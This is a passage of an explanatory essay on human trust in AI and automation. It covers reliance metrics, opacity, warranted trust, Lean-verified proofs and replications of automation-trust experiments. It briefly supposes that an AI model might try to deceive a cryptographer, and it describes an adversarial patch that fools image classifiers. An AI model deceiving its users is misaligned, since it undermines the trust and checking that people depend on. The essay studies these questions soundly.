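Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to separate the two problems. They calculate the score of someone who follows the AI as often as the real person does, but always on the best cases. For Maya and Tom, who each follow it on 17 of the 30 disputed scans, that score is 60 + 17 + 10 = 87. The perfect score is 90, so both lose 3 right answers by not following the AI often enough. Maya loses another 4 and Tom another 14 by following it on the wrong scans.

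Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

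This helps explain why warnings and similar measures can disappoint. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of three interventions meant to improve how people rely on language models. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Suppose a warning made Maya so cautious that she kept all 10 of her own correct answers but followed the AI on only 10 of the 20 scans where it alone was right. Her overreliance would disappear, but her score would fall from 83 to 80.

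Whether that is a bad trade depends on how serious the errors are, as well as how many there are. If overreliance makes Maya miss the disease, while underreliance only sends healthy people for another test, she may do better to be cautious. The warning prevents 2 errors of overreliance but causes 5 more of underreliance, so it is worthwhile if an error of overreliance is more than 2.5 times as bad as one of underreliance.

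### Whether anyone can tell when the system is right

The obvious objection is that people would follow a system only when it was right if they could tell when it was right. The table sorts the scans by the results of later tests, which Maya had not seen. Suppose nothing had indicated who was right on the 30 disputed scans. The AI was right on 20 of them, so her best policy would have been to follow it every time. She would have got 80 scans right overall, and researchers would have recorded 10 cases of overreliance even though she had made the best possible use of what she knew.

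Guo and colleagues make a similar complaint about the usual definition. They instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. Suppose 12 of the disputed scans are blurred, and Maya is right on 8 of these and the AI on 4. On the 18 clear ones, she is right on 2 and the AI on 16. If blurring is the only clue to who is right, she should trust herself on blurred scans and the AI on clear ones, which gives 60 + 8 + 16 = 84 right answers. By this standard, her actual 83 is nearly perfect, though she still made 7 mistakes by the usual definition.

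This amendment seems right, and engineers can accept it without giving up their view. It also answers a worry about luck. Baltes and colleagues note that philosophers distinguish trust that matches a system's real performance from trust that rests on good evidence. A person's trust can match performance by chance, or it can rest on good evidence but fail to match performance because someone has forged the reports. A single good result might be luck, but comparing a person's decisions with a rational decision-maker's over many cases shows whether she uses her information well.

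The view is harder to apply where no later test will reveal the truth. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI correctly tells him that the left path is shorter. He takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. His reliance was appropriate if the question was which path was shorter, but it's doubtful that this was the right question. Benk and Sokol think calibration works for well-defined problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known, and that researchers have applied it too broadly, to problems that aren't well defined.

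Even the driver has a small problem checking her app's advice, because she takes one road and never learns how long the other would have taken. The problem is more serious when a chatbot helps someone plan a career. Raees and Papangelis say that existing measures mostly suit tasks with a fixed right answer, which the output of generative AI often lacks. Benk and Sokol add that an AI may change what its users want, and so the standard by which they judge its advice. The view can still apply to the parts of an answer that someone can check, such as whether a reference exists, but not to the advice as a whole.

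### Who answers for a failure

Suppose one of the two patients whose scans Maya misread by following the AI becomes seriously ill. The case counts as overreliance, but that doesn't settle whether the patient should blame Maya, the hospital that bought the system or the company that made it. Raees and Papangelis report that all three ways of counting assume that the person stays in control and is responsible for the final decision. But if the scan was clear, and the AI was usually right about clear scans, Maya had good reason to follow it, and blaming her may be unfair.

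Engineers can reply that responsibility is a separate question, to be settled through laws and contracts. That is a good defence of their measurements, but it is also a reason to doubt that only appropriate reliance matters. The patient trusted Maya, in the person-directed sense, to look after him, and he wants to know whether she let him down. He can't learn that from a measure of how well she chose between her own answers and the AI's.

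Responsibility may also affect how carefully people choose. Everett and colleagues cite a flight simulation experiment in which people with automated recommendations made more errors, both by acting wrongly and by failing to act. In a simulated drone-strike task, people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI assisted them. Everett and colleagues suggest that a weaker sense of accountability also explains the flight errors. If so, a hospital that wants its doctors to rely on AI appropriately has to make clear who is accountable for mistakes.

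### Whether to hand the decision over

Someone has to decide that an AI should give advice on a question before anyone can count right and wrong answers. Benk and Sokol treat following an AI as one form of delegation, and delegation as only one way of dealing with a hard choice. People can also follow a rule, take a small step and see what happens, or wait. The hiker could have turned back or asked a more experienced walker, but a score for appropriate reliance measures only whether he followed the AI's answer and whether it was right.

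Handing decisions over can also change the people who do it. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person adopts an AI's decision as her own without noticing that she has handed it over. They contrast this with using a calculator, where the person still directs the reasoning. If years of following the AI leave Maya unable to correctly read the 10 scans that it gets wrong, the best possible score falls from 90 to 80. Raees and Papangelis say that studies rarely measure such a loss of skill, and that most of the experiments they reviewed covered only one-off interactions.

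Everett and colleagues consider an AI that could teach and mark students' work as well as human teachers do. Parents and schools could know this, trust the AI exactly as much as it deserved, and still have reasons to keep human teachers. They might think that people should take part in the decisions that shape a child's life. This is a disagreement about what schools are for, and better measures of reliance would not resolve it.

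## Whether trust requires knowing what a system will decide

To follow a system's advice only when it is right, people have to know something about the system in advance. A driver might know which road her navigation app will recommend (the output), how it chooses between roads (the process), or that its choice will usually be the quickest (the standard it will meet). A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. For example, someone who knows that a clock has stopped can predict what it will show in an hour and explain why, but can't rely on it to tell the time.

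Opacity is a lack of knowledge about how a system reaches its decisions. People may still be able to predict what an opaque system will decide, and even when they cannot, they may know whether it will decide well.

### Expecting a win without predicting the moves

Suppose someone bets on a strong chess engine to beat a club player. She can't predict the engine's moves. If she could, she could play as well as it does. Yet she can be almost certain that it will win, because engines like it have beaten far better players. The engine's greater skill is why she expects it to win, and part of the reason she can't predict its moves.

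A program that chose legal moves at random would be just as hard to predict as the engine, and she would be right to bet against it. So she can't judge whether to rely on the engine from her inability to predict its moves. She needs evidence of how well it meets the standard, which here is winning. Knowing how the engine works isn't enough to predict its moves. Its programmer may know exactly how it searches through possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches, but still has to run the program to find out what it will play.

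This is easy in chess because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, the rules never change, and there are records of many games. Most of the disagreement about trusting AI concerns systems that lack these advantages.

### Whether people can trust a system they cannot explain

In Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*, an essay from The Conversation, Mark Bailey argues that trust depends on being able to anticipate what others will do. The largest AI systems have trillions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell from them why a system made a decision. Bailey imagines a self-driving car that must either hit a child who has run in front of it or swerve and risk injuring its passengers. A human driver could explain the choice afterwards, but the car could not. Bailey adds that trust also depends on expecting others to act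 as they should, and that AI fails this condition too because it does not adjust its behaviour to ethical norms as people do.

The example doesn't quite support the claim about prediction. A taxi passenger has no idea which way her driver would swerve, and the driver may not know either. An explanation after the crash comes too late to help her predict the swerve. She can learn from it what sort of reasons the driver acts on, and other people can hold him to it. Chatbots now readily explain their decisions, but this helps only if the explanations are accurate. Koskinen (2023) points out in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that when developers build a second model to explain an opaque one, they cannot guarantee that it shows how the opaque model reached its conclusion. The same doubt applies to a chatbot's account of its own reasoning.

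Bailey is more persuasive about limits. The car might calculate that hitting the child is the best option, while most human drivers would instinctively avoid doing so. People are alike enough to know roughly what others will never do, but a good record in ordinary traffic doesn't establish similar limits for a machine. The passenger needs some assurance that the car will not make certain decisions, though she doesn't need to predict every one. This still means knowing what standard the car meets, but the standard is stricter than being right on average. Bailey sees some value in having a person approve or interrupt a system's decisions, as the US Department of Defense requires, but doubts that this can last once AI systems act on one another's decisions too quickly for anyone to step in.

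Other writers argue almost the opposite, that trust has a role only where the outcome is unknown. Simmel thought that nobody needs to trust someone they know everything about, and Lee and See made uncertainty part of their definition of trust. A driver who has just watched live footage of the whole back road doesn't need to trust her app about it.

These two views are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. The driver no longer needs to trust the app once she knows that the back road is quick. If the app has recommended that road every day this month, she can predict that it will do so tomorrow and still wonder whether the road is quick. Bailey is right that she needs some grounds for expecting a good result, and Simmel is right that she needs no trust if she is certain of one, but neither point requires her to predict the recommendation.

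### Contracts and warranted trust

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) turn this into a set of definitions, starting with vulnerability. A user is vulnerable if she knows that a system's action could, but won't necessarily, lead to something she does not want. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score, for example, knows that the score may be wrong and that the borrower may then default. Like Lee and See, Jacovi and colleagues think there is no trust without risk, so in their view experiments that ask people whether they trust a model with a trivial task don't measure trust.

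The user must also expect something in particular of the system. Jacovi and colleagues call this the contract, a term they base on Hawley's view that trust involves a commitment. A contract can be explicit or implicit, and it can concern accuracy, privacy, equal treatment or anything else a user might want. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if she believes it can do so and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. She can therefore trust a credit-scoring model not to discriminate by race while distrusting its accuracy.

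Jacovi and colleagues use the idea of a contract to explain what it means to trust a model to be correct. Suppose a model predicts which of 100 loan applicants will repay, and gets 50 right, no better than a coin toss. An explanation then shows that it was right for 45 of the 50 applicants with salaries but only 5 of the 50 who are self-employed. The model is no more accurate, but a loan officer who knows the pattern can follow its answers for salaried applicants, reverse them for the self-employed, and get 90 right. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than trusting its general performance.

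This conclusion seems too strong. The person betting on the chess engine could not say which of its moves are mistakes, but she doesn't need to, because she trusts it only to win. A contract can also cover general performance. The loan officer needs the pattern because she has to decide about each applicant separately and the model's overall record is so poor.

Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish warranted trust, which is caused by the system's trustworthiness, from unwarranted trust, which is not. If someone made the system better or worse at keeping the contract, warranted trust would change too. Suppose a company builds an accurate model with an attractive interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even though the model is accurate. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which an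 interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

Under this definition, researchers could test how far trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust a model, secretly making it better or worse, and seeing how much their trust changes. But a large enough failure makes almost any trust look warranted. If the driver's app sent her into a lake, she would stop trusting it even if she had chosen it for its pleasant voice. A more informative test would make the app worse by an amount that ought to affect what she does, and see whether her trust changes. If its error rate rose from 5% to 15%, past her break-even rate of 12.5%, and she noticed nothing for a year, her trust would be warranted in theory but of little use to her.

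On this account, someone can trust a model without being able to predict its answers. Researchers can test whether people can predict a model's answers case by case, which they call simulatability, but Jacovi and colleagues treat successful prediction as a sign that trust has served its purpose, not as trust itself. People can also predict answers for a bad reason, such as a feature of the interface that happens to accompany good answers for now.

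Trust also doesn't require knowing how a system reaches its decisions, though that knowledge is one source of warranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic when the user understands how the model reasons and finds that this matches her idea of good reasoning, as when a doctor supports a claim with respectable studies. A layman may follow every branch of a small decision tree about a rare disease and still have no idea whether it is sensible, so a simple model isn't enough for intrinsic trust. Trust is extrinsic when it comes from evidence of how the model behaves, as when a doctor has a long history of correct diagnoses. That evidence can be an expert's opinion, results from real use, or a set of test cases with known answers.

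### Believing the results of an opaque process

Philosophers of science have examined extrinsic trust in the most detail, because scientists already depend on simulations that nobody can follow step by step. Paul Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to people if, given human limitations, they could never know everything in it that matters to the result. Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that scientists can still be justified in believing the results of such a process, a view they call computational reliabilism.

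Durán and Formanek adapt Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. One good cup may be luck, but if a reliable machine made it and you still have the machine, your next cup is more likely to be good. Durán and Formanek apply the theory to computer simulations. They argue that a person's belief about the results is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, even if no one has examined the simulation's steps.

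Their version is stricter than Goldman's, because researchers must also have reasons to think the simulation reliable. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such reasons. Researchers can verify that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validate the results against measurements of the world. They can build several different models and see whether they agree, as epidemiologists did with two simulations of influenza in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that represented whole populations linked by travel. They can check how often similar simulations have succeeded or failed. They can also consult experts, which Durán and Formanek consider weak evidence by itself. Each source must itself be reliable. For example, a simulation that needs random numbers can be no more reliable than the program that generates them. Durán and Formanek admit they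 cannot say where this chain of requirements ends.

Durán applies the view to algorithms in *Beyond transparency* (2025) and argues that seeing inside an algorithm is the wrong test. In one example, an algorithm classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. Durán argues that if transparency were enough, anyone who could see how the algorithm worked would be justified in believing its verdicts, whereas assessing its reliability would show that nobody should believe them. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) states the view more cautiously. On its account, reliability gives a person defeasible reasons, which further evidence can overturn, to use a system's outputs in deciding what to do. The paper also counts a person and an AI doing better together than either does alone as a sign of reliability, as happened when Maya got 83 scans right.

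Ganapini (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, distinguishes believing a result from acting on it when summarising work by Durán and Karin Jongsma on medical AI. Durán and Jongsma think a doctor can be justified in believing a reliable system's diagnosis, but should rarely treat it as sufficient reason to prescribe a treatment. This is plainly right in part, since a dermatologist may believe a system's diagnosis that a mole is harmless and still remove it, because the operation is minor and a missed cancer could kill the patient. But it doesn't follow that a doctor's own judgement will improve the decision. Tom, who also made the final decision, got 73 scans right when the AI alone would have got 80.

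### When conditions change

Goldman's espresso machine is likely to make good coffee tomorrow if conditions are similar to today's. Durán and Formanek include this condition when they say that a process reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one. With machine learning, it can be hard to tell which situations are similar.

Suppose a diagnostic system gets 300 scans in a row right. A system with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰), so the hospital has fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. The calculation assumes that the next scan involves the same kind of patient and scanner as the first 300, and that the system hasn't changed. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the record may no longer apply. Jacovi and colleagues say that extrinsic trust is trust in the evaluation, and is warranted only if the test cases resemble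 the ones the user will face.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses both changes in the data and updates to the system. An update meant to keep a system accurate can also make it behave differently in ways its users don't understand. The paper also objects to the advice that a doctor who disagrees with a system should defer to whichever of them is more reliable. Reliability depends on how one describes the task, and different descriptions can favour different parties, so someone has to decide which cases count before a track record can settle whose judgement to prefer. The AI was right about more of the 100 scans than Maya was, but on the blurred scans where they disagreed, she was right twice as often.

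People may also misjudge which cases are alike. Koskinen describes an experiment in which Tom Brown and his colleagues designed a small, round, brightly coloured patch that anyone could print out and put in a scene. It looks like a jumble of colours to a person, but image classifiers labelled pictures containing it as a toaster, whatever else was in them. A photograph of a banana with a sticker beside it seems to us much like any other photograph of a banana, so we would have expected a classifier with an excellent record on bananas to label it correctly. This is the best reason for wanting to know how a system decides, because someone who understood what the classifier was responding to would have a better idea of when its record is no longer reliable.

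Koskinen's objection to computational reliabilism is that it justifies reliance but not trust. Scientists depend on instruments they don't understand, but until recently someone always understood the instrument, could answer for it, and deserved their trust. No such person exists for an essentially opaque system. Koskinen is right that nobody can answer for every choice implicit in the system's results. Scientists, like other users, can still trust its makers to have tested it properly, but Koskinen thinks science has relied on more than that.

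### Measuring the leap of faith

A system that outperforms experts will sometimes disagree with them, which makes it hard for anyone to trust it on the basis of its reasoning. Frame, Stothart and colleagues (2024), in *Whether to trust*, argue that even an expert then has to take a leap of faith from what she expected to what the system recommends. They propose to measure the size of that leap by giving two programs the same data and goal. One program follows rules that experts have checked against their own thinking, and the other uses machine learning.

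The researchers tried this with sleep advice in a three-month pilot involving ten healthy people aged 40 to 55. Devices recorded data such as their sleep, light exposure and bedroom temperature. Each participant checked that the data looked right and chose a goal, either more sleep or more deep sleep. The programs then rated possible changes, such as drinking less coffee or getting more daylight, and displayed the ratings in a "leap of faith matrix". The vertical axis showed how far the participant was from expert-approved best practice, and the horizontal axis showed how important each factor was in a machine-learning model of that participant's own sleep. Participants could readily accept advice that rated high on both axes, and needed a leap of faith only where the two ratings differed.

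Besides allowing enough time in bed, participants chose up to three changes and tried to keep to them for a month. Frame and colleagues divided the average machine-learning score of each person's choices by those choices' average score under the rules. One participant's ratio was 1.1 (2.5 divided by 2.25) and another's was 0.25 (0.5 divided by 2). Only two of the ten had ratios above 1, so most people leaned towards the rules. The number rose to three when the researchers counted only the changes people actually made. Participants who made changes that the machine-learning model rated highly tended to gain more sleep. The model's scores accounted for 76% of the variation in how much total sleep improved and 54% for deep sleep.

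A study of ten people with no control group cannot show that the machine-learning advice caused the improvement, and Frame and colleagues expect that some of it was a placebo effect. The ratio also doesn't quite measure leaps. Someone who picks only changes that both programs give 3 stars has a ratio of 1 and has taken no leap. Someone who picks one change with 3 stars from the model and none from the rules, and another with the reverse, also has a ratio of 1, although the first choice was a considerable leap. The matrix is more useful because it shows users where they would be departing from expert opinion. It can't show them whether the model or the experts are right, and the two programs may both be wrong even when they agree.

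### Proofs that a computer can check

People can check some outputs without knowing how they were produced or how reliable the source has been. If a stranger says that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can check by multiplying, regardless of how the stranger found the two numbers or how often he has been wrong before. Mathematical proofs can be like this if someone writes them in a language that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a proof assistant such as Lean verifies the logic of a proof by algorithm and requires every step, including the trivial ones that human authors leave out.

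In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers, with proofs in Lean. An internal research version of the company's Claude model found the results, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of these methods, and the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. A cryptographer who accepts the theorems need not trust Claude. The model could be careless, or even trying to deceive her, and a proof that passed Lean's check would still be a proof. She doesn't know how the model came up with the argument or what it will produce next, but she can confirm that this output meets the standard, whereas the person betting on the chess engine can only expect that its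 output will.

She does have to trust other things, including Lean itself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such claims, mentions that Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness. Someone also has to run the check, which can be a large job. The Xena author needed a machine with 96 processor cores to compile the 13 million lines of Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But Lean checks everybody's proofs, so work on its soundness benefits all of them, whereas each model has to earn its own reputation for good mathematics.

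A reader must also know what the theorem says. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, warn that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, not that the statement means what the reader thinks. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this immediately, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of mathematics that AI has translated into Lean, carries a notice that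 people still need to verify whether the formal statements are faithful to the originals. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) adds that a successful check does not show that the original written argument is correct, because an AI may have changed the argument while translating it.

Even a reader who understands the theorem may not know what to do about it. In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Richard DeMillo complains that news coverage described Anthropic's results as cracking advanced encryption. The theorem describes how the attack's work grows as n, one measure of the lattice's size, increases. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, the current US standards keep n at 256 and increase a different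 parameter to gain security. Against those standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than earlier attacks that were already impractical. This figure is an estimate the panel made with help from AI models, not a theorem. A bank deciding whether to change its encryption therefore has to trust the cryptographers' judgement, but it doesn't have to trust the model that found the proof.

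Anthropic also told the panel that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. This is reassuring, but Lean cannot check a report that a search found nothing. Its value depends on how thoroughly Anthropic searched and whether it has described the search honestly. The panel has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they spent on each.

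## Whether faith and trust can be told apart in behaviour

A cryptographer who acts on Anthropic's report that it found no better attack acts the same way whether she trusts the company or has faith in it. On Faulkner's account, her behaviour would differ only after a lot of evidence against the report had built up. Psychologists have looked for faith in machines mainly by asking people to rate their faith. Other researchers have let a machine fail in front of people and recorded whether they kept following it. The ratings measure something milder than Faulkner's faith, and people who keep following a faulty machine often do so for reasons unrelated to faith.

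### From couples to machines

The ratings come from research on couples. In *Trust in close relationships* (1985), John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna divided trust in a partner into predictability, dependability and faith. Predictability concerns how consistently the partner behaves, and dependability concerns the partner's character. Faith is a feeling of security about the partner's care in an uncertain future. The researchers thought trust develops in this order, with people first noticing how a partner acts, then forming a view of the partner's character, and finally feeling secure about situations the couple has never faced.

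Rempel and colleagues based a questionnaire, the Trust Scale, on this model. Seven of its 17 statements are about faith. One describes feeling certain that a partner will share things even when there is no reason to expect it. That is certainty without evidence, whereas Faulkner's faith can persist despite contrary evidence. The statement closest to his idea, about believing a partner whose excuses sound unlikely, is counted towards dependability. Rempel and Holmes's revised *Trust Scale* (1986) also puts a statement about believing the unbelievable under dependability.

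In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel now calls the 1985 study "seriously under-powered" and its results preliminary. He adds that there is still little research on how trust develops.

In a later experiment, Rempel and Holmes asked 82 couples to discuss a difficult issue in their relationship and then rate moments from a recording of the discussion. Beforehand, some couples recalled a time when a partner had let them down. Among couples with high trust, those who had recalled a letdown reacted most positively to the discussion. Rempel thinks such couples fit disappointments into a favourable view of the relationship. This resembles the resistance to evidence that Faulkner finds in faith, but Faulkner also thinks people who trust each other discount some bad news, so the couples could have had either faith or trust.

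### The pasteurising plant

In 1994 Bonnie Muir proposed that trust in an unfamiliar machine develops in the same order as trust in a partner. Machines have no caring motives to have faith in, so she redefined faith as the expectation that a machine will perform well in future situations, beyond what its behaviour so far can show. She and Neville Moray published a test of the theory in 1996. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, describes their method and repeats the experiment. (This is Jieun Lee, not the Lee of Lee and See.)

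Participants operated a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. Raw milk flowed from a vat through a heater. If it came out at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius, it counted as output. Hotter milk was burnt and went to waste, and cooler milk went back to the vat. Participants controlled the heater by hand, but they could either set the pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. They then rated the pump by marking a 100-millimetre line, which ran from "not at all" or "none at all" to "extremely high". The questions included these:

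- Predictability: how far can you predict the pump's behaviour from moment to moment?
- Dependability: how far can you "count on the pump to do its job"?
- Faith: how far will the pump "be able to cope with other system states in the future"?
- Overall trust: how far do you trust the pump?

Muir and Moray used regression to find out which of the first three ratings best predicted overall trust at different stages of training. Faith was the best predictor early on, followed by dependability and then predictability. Muir's theory had implied the reverse, with predictability mattering most at first and faith last.

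This order makes some sense. A new operator has seen little of how the pump behaves, so any trust she has in it must go beyond the evidence, much as Möllering's leap of faith suggests. As she gains experience, she can base her trust on what she has seen.

But according to Lee, the sample was only six male engineering students. If each student gave one set of ratings, three columns of random numbers would account for 60% of the variation in trust on average. (With k random predictors and n people, the average share is k/(n − 1), or 3/5 here.) A ranking of three predictors from so few people could easily change with another six.

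Other results from the same research do not look like faith in Faulkner's sense. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced trust, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Operators also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. On Buchak's account, choosing to commit without looking for more evidence is a mark of faith. The operators therefore showed something like Buchak's faith before a fault appeared, but not Faulkner's afterwards. A simpler explanation for the reduced monitoring is that someone who has to run a heater by hand has good reason to take her eyes off a pump that seems to be working.

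### Attempts to repeat the result

Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, rebuilt the plant and ran the experiment again. In an earlier conference abstract, *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, the researchers had predicted that faith would come first, as Muir and Moray had found. Twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan took part, but three let the plant crash, which left nine. Lee's thesis gives the share of the variation in overall trust that each rating accounted for by itself:

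| Stage | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| First training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| Last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| Running a plant without errors | 69% | 90% | 52% |

Dependability was the best predictor at every stage. Nine people is a small sample, but a single random predictor would account for only about 12.5% of the variation on average, so 90% is unlikely to be chance. The ranking is less certain than the percentages suggest, because at two stages the ratings of predictability and dependability overlapped so much that regression could barely separate their effects. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the replication attempt as failed.

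Lee suggests that people have changed since the 1980s because automation is now familiar. Her participants left the pump on automatic about 64% of the time, compared with about 12% in the original experiment. She also mentions that the participants came from different cultures and that she had to guess some of the plant's settings. The original result may also have been due to chance.

In *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (2022), Long, Lee and colleagues reported two more experiments, the second with engineering students like those in the original study. Dependability was again the best predictor of trust at first, and predictability and faith became important later.

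Lee's thesis, which draws partly on the same work, describes a version with twelve engineering students, two of whom crashed the plant. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at three of the four stages. But at the last training session, faith accounted for 72% of the variation in trust and dependability for only 24%. Faith was also the best predictor when participants said they understood how the heater worked. If rated faith made up for missing knowledge, it should have mattered most at the beginning, when they knew least. With so few people, this result too may be due to chance, but someone who understands a mechanism has better grounds for predicting how it will behave in new conditions.

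Lee also tried the questions on 56 drivers aged 19 to 75, who used a partly automated car in a simulator. Half of them received a detailed explanation of why the car might hand back control. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at nearly every stage. The clearest exception came after a practice drive, when faith accounted for 85% of the variation in trust among drivers who had received less explanation, and dependability for 76%. This is the nearest any of these replications came to Muir and Moray's result, but it may mean little, because the thesis's list of questions for this experiment gives faith and dependability the same wording. If this isn't a misprint, drivers answered the same question twice, and the gap between 85% and 76% is noise.

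### What rated faith leaves out

Dependability ratings may match trust ratings partly because of how the questions are worded. Saying that you can count on a pump to do its job is almost the same as saying that you trust it, so the two ratings ought to agree. Rating faith requires a forecast about other conditions, and an operator could trust the pump completely with today's milk but doubt that it would cope with a power cut. The replications are therefore good evidence against Muir and Moray's order, but weaker evidence that trust in machines grows from dependability.

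The larger problem is that someone can rate their faith highly without having faith in the philosophers' sense. Every prediction goes beyond what someone has observed. Suppose an engineer has tested a pump under forty conditions and expects it to cope with the forty-first. She will rate her faith near the top of the scale. If the pump then fails, she will lower her rating, and she may not have cared much either way. Someone with Faulkner's kind of faith would also give a rating near the top, but she would want the pump to cope and would ordinarily go on accepting that it will even after it had failed. Their ratings can't distinguish these two people until something goes wrong.

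### How much one failure should matter

On the third of four drives, Lee's simulated car suddenly handed control back to the driver, because of either fog or a malfunction. The fourth drive was free of errors. At each stage Lee asked the 56 drivers whether they trusted the car. The number who said yes was 28 after the initial instructions, 47 just before the failure, 43 just after it, and 46 after the final drive. The average trust rating also dipped after the failure, though not significantly, and then rose by about 6 points out of 100.

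These drivers resisted the evidence only slightly, if at all. The car had handled several difficult situations before it failed, and it warned them when it did. They had also learned that they could take over safely. A driver who was keeping track of the car's performance could reasonably have kept trusting it.

Whether someone is resisting evidence depends on what other evidence she has. Suppose a woman has asked a chatbot 50 questions of a certain kind, and it answered 45 of them correctly. It then gets three of the next six wrong. Her record is now 48 right out of 56, so her estimate of its accuracy should fall only from 90% to about 86%. A man who had never used it before would have only the six answers to go on, and might reasonably think it was right half the time. If both keep following the chatbot, his behaviour is more puzzling than hers. (Her old record would count for less if the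 new questions were of a different kind.)

This makes faith harder to detect than Faulkner's example of the mother and her son might suggest. The mother sees repeated thefts, whereas most experiments show people only one or a few failures. But predictive trust, unlike trust in a person, should follow the evidence from the start. If people have good alternatives and no previous record to consider, even a few failures should begin to distinguish predictive trust from faith.

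### Abandoning an algorithm that errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports a well-known set of experiments in which people gave up on an algorithm too soon. Participants chose between forecasts from a statistical model and forecasts from a person, who in some experiments was the participant. The forecasts were about how well business students would do or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and accurate forecasts earned participants more money. The model made mistakes but was more accurate than people on average. Participants who had watched it make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

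These participants did not have Faulkner's faith in the model, because they abandoned it when the evidence overall favoured keeping it. They might still have rated their faith in it highly beforehand. Someone who expects a machine to cope with everything can be more surprised by a single error than someone who expects it to be right nine times out of ten. A high score on Muir's question could therefore go with a readiness to abandon a machine, the opposite of what "faith" suggests.

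If anyone in these experiments had faith, it may have been in human judgement. Participants stayed with a forecaster, sometimes themselves, whom they had seen do worse than the model, and many people would like to think that their own judgement beats a formula. But Dietvorst and colleagues also found that participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Anyone who believes this, even if it is wrong for this task, has a reason other than faith to discount a person's early errors and expect the model's to continue.

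### Following a robot that has just failed

Robinette and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, found what looks like the reverse. A robot guided each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it went into the wrong room and circled before finding the right one. An alarm then sounded and artificial smoke filled the corridor. The robot pointed towards a back exit, although participants could have left through the marked doorway they had come in by. All 26 followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it get lost. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave through the door they had come in by.

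Unlike the woman with the chatbot, these participants had no long record of success to weigh against the failure. Even so, the experiment is weak evidence of faith. An alarm leaves little time to think, and the robot was the most obvious source of guidance in a smoky corridor. It carried a sign identifying it as an emergency guide, so participants may have assumed that somebody had programmed it with the exits, even though it had trouble finding a meeting room. Some may have guessed that the fire was part of the experiment. None of these explanations involves wanting the robot to be right, beyond the wish anyone in a fire would have to be shown the correct exit.

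The failure may also have had some effect. Thirteen of the 26 had seen the robot fail, and all thirteen followed it. Even if each had only a 79% chance of following, this would happen about one time in twenty (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05). When everyone follows a robot that has worked well, researchers can detect a loss of trust only if it is large enough to stop someone from following.

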